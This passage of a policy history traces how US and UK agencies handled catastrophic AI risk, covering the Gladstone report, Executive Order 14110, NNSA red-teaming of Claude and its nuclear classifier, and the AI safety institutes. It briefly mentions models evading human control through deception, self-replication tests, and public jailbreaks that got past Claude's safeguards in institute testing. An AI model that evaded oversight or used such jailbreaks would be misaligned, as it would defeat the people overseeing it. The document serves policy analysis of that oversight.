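Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that before ChatGPT, practically any policymaker would take AI safety researchers' warnings seriously if someone explained them clearly. Afterwards the debate polarised between technology companies lobbying for light regulation and people demanding a complete halt. Gladstone's requests had changed too. In 2021 the brothers mainly wanted officials to understand the risk, but by 2024 they wanted officials to support specific restrictions on a large industry.

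### What Gladstone proposed

Gladstone delivered its 247-page report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), to the department on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March. The report drew on conversations with more than 200 people from the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety organisations and the leading AI developers. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that Gladstone had sought out sceptics as well as worried researchers. Gladstone also held workshops at which weapons experts from across the government looked for faults in its analysis and recommendations.

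The Gladstone report divided the danger into two categories, weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization covered AI systems that could help design or carry out catastrophic biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or control swarms of robots. On loss of control, the report said there was reason to believe that systems built with current techniques could be uncontrollable. It argued that competition made both dangers worse. The first company to build AI that outperforms people at every important task might collect most of the profits, so each developer had a strong incentive to put speed ahead of safety.

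Harris and colleagues described these risks as "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling". An AI system that helps a terrorist make a pathogen is clearly a matter for a nonproliferation bureau. Loss of control fits less easily, but the authors linked it to nonproliferation by arguing that the spread of AI capabilities increases both risks. Presumably, the more organisations have a powerful system, the more of them could lose control of it. But stopping the spread would not help if a leading American company lost control of its own model, so the authors also needed domestic regulation. They grouped their proposals into five "lines of effort".

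| Line of effort | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Interim safeguards, over one to three years | An observatory to follow advanced AI, temporary safety rules for developers, a task force to oversee the rules, and controls on the AI supply chain, including exports |
| Preparedness | Working groups, training for officials, a system of warning signs, and contingency plans |
| Technical research | Federal funding for safety research, and standards for safe and secure development |
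| Permanent domestic law, for four years ahead and beyond | A new licensing agency, with civil and criminal liability for harm |
| International law | An agency to verify that countries follow the safeguards, and a supply-chain control regime with allies |

The new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, would have had the power to make rules and issue licences. According to TIME, the Gladstone report called for Congress to outlaw training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Below that limit, developers near the frontier would have needed the government's permission to train and release new models. The report also urged the government to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model, possibly with jail sentences for offenders. Edouard Harris said he and his co-authors had looked hard for an alternative,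 but a developer cannot take back weights once they are public, and users can cheaply remove a model's safety training.

The bureau had asked for the plan but could carry out only a small part of it. Its fund pays for projects, and the bureau could not license an American company or write criminal law. Gladstone addressed the plan to the whole government, including Congress.

### Breakout time and the compute limits

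Harris and colleagues took their main measure from nuclear nonproliferation. A country's breakout time is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb once it decided to do so. Negotiators try to lengthen it, for example by limiting the number of centrifuges, so that other governments have time to respond. Harris and colleagues defined an AI breakout timeline as the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current best. For example, they described rules meant to keep anyone from matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, in less than 18 months, even under worst-case assumptions.

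In its simplest form, the calculation is:

breakout time = operations needed to train the model ÷ operations the actor can perform per second

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. To stop the actor from performing that many operations in eighteen months (about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds), the regulator would have to keep it below roughly 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. About a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard high-end AI chip of the time, could reach that rate at realistic efficiency. Large technology companies were already buying these chips by the hundred thousand.

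The nuclear comparison is weakest on the amount of work required. Physics sets the work needed to enrich uranium to weapons grade, while better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to match a given AI model. If that requirement halves, a thousand chips that would have taken eighteen months to reproduce GPT-4 can do it in nine. The Gladstone report conceded that progress in algorithms might eventually make it impractical to contain advanced AI by controlling computing power. One response it raised was for the new agency to look into blocking the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, though it accepted that this could harm American industry and might prove unfeasible.

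The compute limits attracted the most detailed criticism. Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI and largely agreed with the Gladstone report about the danger, described its tiers of increasing strictness, which started at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. The report treated a leak of any model above 10²⁴ as a possible threat to national security, and models above 10²⁵ as too dangerous to develop for the time being. By the estimate above, the top tier included GPT-4, which had been on the market for a year. Mowshowitz thought 10²⁷ was the lowest realistic threshold for an outright ban.

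Edouard Harris replied that the numbers were only examples of how to calculate consistent thresholds, and that any fixed number would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but pointed out that people would treat the numbers as proposals. The exchange concerned where to set the limits, and Mowshowitz supported the basic structure of licences and a ceiling.

### The reception

The report's first page carried a disclaimer that the contents did not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government, and the official who spoke to CNN repeated it. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs without some outside shock. Existing policy, including President Biden's 2023 executive order, imposed extra requirements such as reporting on developers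 above certain compute thresholds, but did not forbid training above them. Allen also wondered whether a ban on publishing model weights would simply move open-source developers to Europe.

Other critics objected to the evidence. VentureBeat reported that the chief executive of the AI company Cohere had endorsed a social media post that apparently dismissed the interviews as unscientific. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was more favourable. He saw "a lot of hype" but also many real threats, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024).

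Mowshowitz made the fullest case against the report's evidence while agreeing with most of its conclusions. The alarming statements about AI companies' lack of safeguards came from three people out of about 200, and a sceptic could reasonably assume that these were the three most worried. Mowshowitz wanted to know what percentage of interviewees thought their own company was unprepared. Some interviewees put the chance of an AI catastrophe during 2024 alone at 4 to 20 per cent, but the question was so loose that an election swung by AI might have counted as a catastrophe. On loss of control, the report relied heavily on the fact that many prominent researchers were worried, which would not persuade a reader who already knew that and disagreed.

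These objections are fair. Because Gladstone chose the interviewees, even many interviews cannot show how common a fear is. They can still reveal particular bad practices. One interviewee described a leading company testing newly enhanced AI agents without any monitoring or controls, though readers could not check this account. The bureau may have had more information, since Gladstone had also prepared a separate survey of AI technology for it in 2023.

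Beall's next job made the report look more political. He had left Gladstone to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched on 11 March, the day the report came out, and aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024. When VentureBeat asked about the timing, Jeremie Harris said that Gladstone had played no part in the super PAC and that Beall ran it independently. Harris added that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and that the department had wanted a neutral source of technical analysis. Beall praised the report and called on Congress to pass a first AI safety law, but Congress did not pass one that year.

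Policy entrepreneurs routinely campaign for laws, but campaigning is harder to reconcile with being a neutral assessor, even if the launch date was a coincidence.

### What the bureau did with AI afterwards

TIME asked the department whether the bureau had decided to add AI to its list and did not get an answer. The fund's later calls for proposals are the best public evidence of what the bureau did.

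| Deadline | Money available | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $250,000 | Proliferation and security risks of advanced AI, including accidents and misalignment |
| May 2024 | $2 million | Protecting AI developers against theft, leaks and diversion of their systems |
| November 2024 | $4 million | Safeguards for AI models that design chemicals and biological molecules |
| July 2026 | $4 million | Safeguards for chemical and biological AI models, including models with public weights |

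The fund issued the $2 million call on 1 April 2024, according to HigherGov's 2024 listing, three weeks after Gladstone published its report. The timing and subject suggest that the report had some influence, since Gladstone had warned that foreign rivals could steal American models. The fund planned to bring security experts and AI developers together to agree on good practice, then test the measures at a developer outside the United States. By the end of the year, it had narrowed its focus further. In the U.S. State Department's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, it raised concerns about drug-discovery software that could also identify new substances as potent as nerve agents.

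The budget grew sixteenfold from the first call to the third, but only the first call's description included misalignment. The fund's staff knew chemical and biological weapons well and could judge a proposal to protect a molecular model. They were probably much less able to judge research on whether an AI system would resist correction. The department also reserved the right to fund none of the applicants.

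The department's senior arms-control officials received other advice that fitted AI into existing weapons categories. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary for arms control and international security, asked the International Security Advisory Board, which advises the secretary of state, to study AI. Its report dates from 2023, and the department released it in June 2024. *Secretary of State’s Advisory Board Considers Potential Impact of AI* (Edwards, 2024) summarises the board's findings, which are arranged under seven headings. The headings include nuclear proliferation, biological and chemical threats, autonomous weapons and trade, but not loss of control. The board recommended using AI to detect new nuclear programmes early, encouraging allies to secure gene synthesis, and preparing a diplomatic strategy for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

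### The merger and the Bureau of Emerging Threats

In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a plan to cut the department's staff in the United States by 15 per cent and merge the nonproliferation bureau with its arms-control counterpart. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, notes that the department had already reshuffled these offices four times since the late 1990s. Current and former officials feared the merger would leave fewer senior people working on the subject and drive out specialists. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought money and support for the staff would matter much more than whether the two bureaus merged.

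The merger took effect in July 2025 and created the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. The fund moved there and still covered chemical and biological AI models, so this small part of the work survived a change of government. The fund's 2024 call asked applicants to build on AI principles from the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The U.S. State Department's 2026 version dropped that request and asked instead for results that "protect national security" and safeguards that burden developers as little as possible.

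The wider responsibility for AI went to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which builds on a Biden-era special envoy's post that coordinated the department's policy on AI and other new technologies. Expert Insights' *US Launches Bureau Of Emerging Threats* reports that the diplomat Anny Vu leads the bureau and that one of its five offices covers disruptive technology. In March 2026, under secretary Thomas DiNanno told a Senate committee that the bureau leads the department's work on AI-related threats to national security. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026), he also said that the department had previously failed to anticipate or respond to adversaries' use of new technology as a weapon. That claim is hard to reconcile with the study the nonproliferation bureau commissioned in 2022, or with its calls for proposals in 2024.

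The new bureau has a standing duty on AI, which the nonproliferation bureau never publicly acknowledged having, but that duty covers less of the risk than the 2022 study did. DiNanno described the new bureau's AI work as promoting American AI security abroad and punishing adversaries who misuse AI, and officials told ABC News that the bureau would concentrate on Iran, China, Russia, North Korea and foreign terrorist groups. That work would not obviously cover an American company losing control of its own model.

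The regulator Gladstone had proposed was no closer to being created. ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* (2026) reports that the department formally notified Congress of the new bureau on the day the White House released its national framework for AI. In it, the White House advised Congress against creating any new federal agency to regulate AI.

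## The nuclear and weapons-of-mass-destruction offices, 2023–2026

On 30 October 2023, while Gladstone was still writing its plan for the State Department, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. In 2016 the White House had seen no separate work for agencies on AI's long-term dangers. The order gave departments specific tasks, most due within 90 to 270 days. Those concerning weapons of mass destruction went mainly to the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

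### How the order divided the work

Many of the security provisions in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) concern "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and are, or could easily become, very good at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. The definition covers a model even if its developer has added safeguards.

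The main demand on developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring companies to report their training plans, how they protected model weights from theft, and their safety test results. Until Commerce settled on a better rule, the requirement covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, nearly five times the estimate for GPT-4 that Mowshowitz cited. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

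Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. These thresholds only triggered reports, unlike the limits in Gladstone's plan.

Biden gave the Energy Department, which oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, 270 days to plan and start developing tools to test whether a model's output might pose nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or other threats. The tools also had to work on systems somewhat more capable than those of the day. Homeland Security had 180 days to study how people might misuse AI to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways to regulate or oversee the models involved.

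Biology received extra attention. The Defense Department had to commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, and the White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Agencies that fund life-science research would require grant recipients to buy from suppliers that followed the framework, which put pressure on private suppliers without a new regulation.

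Each of these jobs went to an office that already had the relevant expertise or legal power, as one would expect from Kingdon's criterion of technical feasibility. No office was as clear a match for loss of control. The definition included it, and companies had to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself or spread, but Biden did not assign a particular department to run such tests.

### The division of testing in October 2024

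The order also called for a memorandum on AI and national security. The White House issued it in October 2024 as National Security Memorandum 25, which split the testing of frontier models between agencies.

| Tester | Dangers | Type of test | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models acting autonomously | Voluntary and unclassified, before and after release | Two models within 180 days |
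| National Security Agency | Offensive cyber operations | Classified | Ability to test within 120 days |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), in the Energy Department | Nuclear and radiological threats | Classified and unclassified | Ability to test within 120 days, first evaluation within 180 |
| Energy Department, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Chemical and biological threats | Classified | Joint plan within 210 days, pilot project within 270 |

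The AI Safety Institute became the companies' "primary port of call", a senior official said, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. Other agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The White House expressly excluded only nuclear risk from the institute's remit.

The institute, the newest and least powerful of these offices, was also responsible for testing whether a model could act maliciously on its own or automate the development of other dangerous models. This was the least familiar of the assigned subjects and the closest any of them came to loss of control. The older security agencies received subjects they already knew.

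No single agency was in charge of testing AI for biological weapons risks, which Biden had stressed most in 2023. The institute would run unclassified tests, the Energy Department would provide facilities for classified ones, and Homeland Security would advise on whether the classified tests were feasible and what the results meant. Even the shortest testing deadline, 120 days, ran out in February 2025, a month after Biden left office.

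### Why nuclear questions went to the NNSA

The NNSA maintains the American nuclear arsenal. It has a special position in AI testing because of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which protects "restricted data", or information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of the material for them. This information is secret even if nobody in the government has reviewed and stamped it.

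A company that wants to test whether its model can explain a secret step in building a weapon needs the correct answer, which it may not lawfully hold. If its staff checked the model's answer against published books, they might mistake nonsense for a dangerous disclosure or fail to recognise a real one. A cleared official cannot mark the answers for them either, because confirming that an answer is right would reveal the secret. For such questions, the tester therefore needs both the clearance and the knowledge. In practice that means the NNSA and its laboratories, although other cleared officials, for example in the Defense Department, can see some restricted data.

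Biology is different because much of the relevant science is public. A company or a civilian institute can hire virologists to write questions and grade the answers, and it needs classified tests for only part of the subject.

The 2024 memorandum required the NNSA to develop automated tests, a way for experts to question models directly, and legal and technical arrangements for moving a company's model into a secure facility. The NNSA had to complete its first evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model. Where appropriate, it also had to test versions retrained or otherwise modified to perform better. The Energy Department would send the president at least one assessment a year, including advice on any corrective action needed to keep restricted data from getting out.

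The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) lists this testing first among seven activities. The others include building large AI facilities and speeding up permits for AI infrastructure, so the department was to promote the technology while checking it for danger.

Legal responsibility was thus clearest for nuclear risk, though this was probably not the risk that AI increased most. Anyone trying to build a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply.

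### Testing Claude and building a classifier

In April 2024, before the memorandum gave the NNSA the job, its experts began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to make the model give dangerous answers. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they worked in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The pilot later expanded to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

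It led to a classifier for everyday use, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. The classifier is a second AI system that reads conversations with Claude and labels those that seem to concern the development of nuclear weapons. It is meant not to flag students of nuclear engineering, patients asking about radiotherapy or people debating arms control.

Limits on what each side could share shaped the classifier's design. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share with Anthropic, and the company turned the list into a classifier. Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations for testing, so it generated artificial prompts from examples the NNSA provided, some concerning and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them. NNSA staff checked the labels, Anthropic made adjustments, and they repeated the process. FedScoop's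 *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of test prompts at more than 300. Anthropic found the differences between a security agency and a private company harder to overcome than the technical problems.

In this test the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and did not flag a single harmless one. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Since all the errors were missed prompts, these figures also reveal the make-up of the test:

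share of concerning prompts = (1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

Nearly three-quarters of the prompts were therefore concerning, so if the set had about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Finding no false alarms among 80 cases is encouraging, but by a common rule of thumb (3 ÷ 80), the true rate of false alarms for similar prompts could still be nearly 4 per cent. In real use, almost every conversation about nuclear matters is harmless, so even a much lower rate could produce more false alarms than real detections.

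The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some people who were only discussing current affairs. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test in one respect, because the red-teamers had not written their prompts with the classifier in mind, but the prompts were still deliberate tests rather than attempts by real proliferators.

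Through this work, government experts built some of their knowledge into a working safeguard without revealing the underlying secrets. But it depended on Anthropic's consent throughout. The company chose to submit its models, runs the classifier, and decides what happens to flagged users. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and adopting it would be voluntary.

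### The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office

Homeland Security gave its CBRN study to the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which supplied radiation detectors, trained local responders and watched for biological threats. Staff morale had been low, and outsiders had questioned the office's main programmes, since the department created it in 2017, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Revamps Health Office as Lawmakers Plan Broader Overhaul*. Its legal authorisation was due to expire on 21 December 2023, 52 days after Biden signed the order. Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office’s salvation* (2023) reports that hundreds of employees were at risk of losing their jobs, and that assistant secretary Mary Ellen Callahan had held an "emotionally fraught" meeting with them.

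Congress let the authorisation lapse but continued to fund the office. Callahan later told a House subcommittee that uncertainty was driving people away. The office lost 24 people, about a tenth of its staff, between October and February, according to Federal News Network's count. It was working on the AI study during those months.

The office consulted other agencies, academics and AI laboratories for its 24-page report, which it finished in late April 2024, roughly on time. The department published the report on 21 June, according to MeriTalk. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* summarises its conclusion that AI, combined with weaknesses in American rules on biological and chemical security, could lead to dangerous research results, intended or not. The rules were a problem even without AI, so part of the remedy was up to the regulators of laboratories and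 chemicals. The office also found that AI developers tested their own models but that their methods varied, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Biden had asked for advice on regulation, but the recommendations GZERO Media highlights are milder: agreement between agencies, new guidelines for handling sensitive scientific data, and a "safe harbour" for people who report a danger. CDO Magazine adds that the office wanted to use Homeland Security's AI safety advisory board to share information and good practice.

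Callahan explained the safe harbour in GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*. She wanted laboratory workers and suppliers to report anything that looked wrong, including new threats they had created by accident. She said that protecting them from civil or criminal prosecution might need regulation, so her office could propose the idea but not carry out its most important part.

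The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposed dismantling the office. Callahan, who had left in 2025, objected in *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill. She opened with a scenario of drones spraying a chemical agent over a packed stadium, perhaps because legislators could picture that more easily than a chatbot coaching a terrorist. In February 2026 Representative Ogles introduced the *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* to extend the office's authorisation. Congress instead accepted the administration's proposal in that year's spending act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026).

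The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* shows in a twenty-line table where the work went. Congress divided about $375 million among seven parts of the department. The Federal Emergency Management Agency received the most, about $217 million, largely for training, local programmes and support. Customs and Border Protection took over the radiation scanners at ports and border crossings. The department's policy office took over CBRN risk assessment and the planning of detection systems, with $33 million for both. The risk assessment work is probably the nearest successor to the AI study, though no line in the table mentions AI.

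A senior civil servant replaced the assistant secretary as coordinator. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thought some of the transfers made sense but expected the change to considerably reduce the subject's influence in the department. Coyle also noted that the section of the US Code describing the office still needed rewriting to match the reorganisation, so the office remained in law after it had closed.

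### What outlasted the revocation of the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In a second order that month (Federal Register, 2025), he told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The reporting requirement for developers lost its basis because it had depended on Biden's instruction to the Commerce Department. The revocation did not stop the CBRN study, which was already complete and had no continuing programme.

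The October 2024 memorandum, a separate document, stayed in place until Trump replaced it in June 2026. The NNSA therefore formally kept its assignment to test models for more than sixteen months of the new administration, and it finished the classifier during that time.

This was only partly due to the memorandum, since the NNSA had begun work on Claude six months before the memorandum came out. The laws on nuclear secrecy did not depend on Biden's order, and the laboratories already had secure computers and staff with security clearances. Both parties also support preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and Anthropic wanted help it could not get elsewhere.

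The closure of the Homeland Security office suggests that this last point mattered, though the office's uncertain legal position and old quarrels over its programmes are simpler explanations. That office also had specialists and was written into law, but an AI company that wanted advice on biological or chemical threats could hire its own experts or go to the AI Safety Institute. There is no sign that Congress considered the office's AI work.

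The new administration also considered a larger role for the Energy Department. In mid-2025 the future of the AI Safety Institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was in doubt. According to Horizon, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, mentioned the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies as places to evaluate AI's CBRN risks. The Energy Department's three weapons laboratories have classified facilities and expertise beyond nuclear weapons.

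### The Energy Department's later tasks

The department's next large AI assignment was to build a platform for training models and running AI agents. Trump launched the programme, called the Genesis Mission, in November 2025 to join the department's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in it. Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* compares its intended scale to that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. When Anthropic announced its part in Genesis, it listed the nuclear classifier among its past projects with the department, but for future work it mainly hoped to use Claude to speed up research.

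In June 2026 Trump issued two documents on AI and security. One was Executive Order 14409, which gave the Energy Department nothing to do. The other replaced Biden's memorandum, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) names the secretary of energy in several places:

- The secretary was to apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission.
- With other agencies, the department was to help plan secure computing facilities and an AI "test range", and to set up exchanges of data and models.
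- It was to join the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies in helping willing companies protect their models. One threat was distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. The help could include joint red-teaming.
- It would also contribute to a strategy for managing AI risk in the national security agencies.

Most of this concerns the government's own use of AI or the protection of American models from foreigners. The new memorandum's public text omits the requirement to test frontier models for nuclear risk and the annual assessment for the president. The White House asked the director of national intelligence and the Defense Department, acting through the National Security Agency, for standard methods of testing AI. It did not ask the secretary of energy. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may have restored the nuclear task. The NNSA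 could also continue testing under its older powers, so the omission does not prove that testing stopped.

"Controllability" does appear, meaning the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to the opposite of loss of control. But the requirement applies only to AI that national security agencies adopt, so it would not cover a company's model that no such agency uses.

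### How the two offices meet the five conditions

| Condition | NNSA | Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Explicit from October 2024 to June 2026. Since then, only its older duty to protect nuclear secrets is public. | A single study in 2024. Homeland Security then had a continuing duty to advise on tests. |
| Staff | Weapons specialists tested Claude for a year, but the memorandum did not create a dedicated AI unit. | CBRN specialists who had other main duties |
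| Money | Existing budgets | Existing budgets until 2026 |
| Authority | No power to demand a model, but strong legal control over nuclear secrets | Advice only |
| Change of government | The work continued after January 2025. | The office outlasted January 2025 but closed the following year. |

The Homeland Security office was only a temporary home for work on catastrophic AI risk. It had no power to enforce its recommendations, and when Congress divided the office's budget, no part of the department received AI as a separate responsibility.

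The NNSA comes much closer for nuclear misuse. Its weakest points are money and authority over developers.

The Atomic Energy Act might give the government more authority. If a commercial model could produce restricted data, officials could argue that the developer disclosed nuclear secrets each time the model did so. Biden's memorandum pointed in this direction by requesting advice on corrective action under the Act. The Act's reach is uncertain because it was written long before machines could work out secrets they had not been given. It also would not help against a model that helped someone grow a virus or resisted its operators' attempts to shut it down.

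## The American and British AI safety institutes and their turn to security

Britain and the United States set up new civilian bodies for dangers that nuclear secrecy law did not cover. Each country announced an AI Safety Institute in early November 2023, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release. By June 2025 both governments had removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

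### Britain's taskforce and institute

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models. The government modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which had recruited outsiders, answered to the prime minister, and bought vaccines much faster than government departments normally make purchases. In June the government appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April arguing that companies should slow their race towards "God-like AI".

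Kingdon's account fits this case well. ChatGPT had made a distant worry pressing, Hogarth was already arguing for action, the Vaccine Taskforce offered a familiar way to organise it, and an elected leader backed the plan. Oddly, nobody yet knew how to test a model for most of these dangers, so Sunak's government paid a team to find out. This plan was technically feasible because the government could recruit scientists, even though it could not yet prevent loss of control.

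Security officials took part almost from the start. The taskforce's advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser. It also included researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Paul Christiano, who later joined the American institute. The taskforce stayed in a civilian department, where it could hire academics and publish its work, but it could consult security officials about classified threats.

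When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the government gave it three jobs: testing advanced models, doing basic research on safety, and sharing information. Its tests were to cover dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons and hacking, as well as effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. The government also said that the institute was not a regulator.

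The institute survived the change of government in July 2024. That November Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, promised a law that would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government had not introduced the bill by the end of 2025.

### The American institute inside NIST

NIST had little history of enforcing rules, which was part of its appeal. Companies knew it for voluntary standards, including a framework for managing AI risk published in January 2023. NIST (2024) described the institute's purpose as advancing "the science of AI safety" and addressing the risks of advanced systems through tests and guidelines. Developers could refuse the institute's requests for access to their models.

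The American institute's first serious dispute was over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing at least two unnamed sources, that some NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it. They feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism, and to the view that present decisions should give great weight to the far future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Christiano had publicly suggested that the chance of disaster soon after AI reached human level was about 50 percent. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo still named Christiano head of AI safety in April, and no public wave of resignations followed.

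The report relies on anonymous sources, so the number of objectors is unknown. Their objection makes sense because NIST's authority comes from measuring things that exist, and Christiano was known for estimating the odds of something that had never happened. But Christiano also had unusually relevant experience, having helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback as a researcher at OpenAI. Christiano's nonprofit had later run some of the first tests of whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources. Few people outside the companies had done that kind of work, so Raimondo could hardly have filled the post from within NIST.

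### Testing agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. That autumn it and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the public could use them.

The tests of Claude covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Skill at AI development matters for loss of control because a model that can do AI research could speed up the creation of its own successors. To test the safeguards, the American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. These worked in most cases. Anthropic had already planned the release, and the agreement did not let either institute stop it.

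In October 2024, Biden's memorandum made the institute the companies' main point of contact. Its standing among the security agencies rose the next month, when the Commerce Department set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which the institute chaired. Members came from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to pool expertise and develop joint tests for nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber dangers, threats to infrastructure, and conventional military uses.

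A small civilian office was therefore chairing a group of much larger security agencies. Little is public about the taskforce's work, so it is unclear how much testing resulted. Its timing may have mattered more, because two months before Biden left office it gave a stake in the institute's work to the agencies most likely to keep their influence under a Republican president.

### The two renamings

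Kyle renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Kyle said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. It would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

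The American institute was in a weaker position. Its director had left in February, and the Trump administration had left it out of the Paris summit. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), published on 29 May, describes a draft press release under which the institute would keep "safety" in its name and largely the same responsibilities. Five days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), Lutnick complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. But in the same statement he said CAISI would ensure that AI systems met "our national security standards", and most of its new tasks concerned security.

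| | United States, June 2025 | Britain, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Voluntary agreements with developers, guidelines, and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Tests of advanced models for the same dangers, and technical research |
| Dropped | The general aim of addressing the risks of advanced AI | Bias and freedom of speech |
| Added | Assessing rival countries' models, tracking international competition, and opposing burdensome foreign regulation | A team on criminal misuse, and closer work with defence scientists |

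Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) found much continuity, since the office would still write guidance and run evaluations. In slides shown to an advisory committee that month, NIST (2025) said that CAISI would remain inside the standards agency and be industry's primary point of contact in government.

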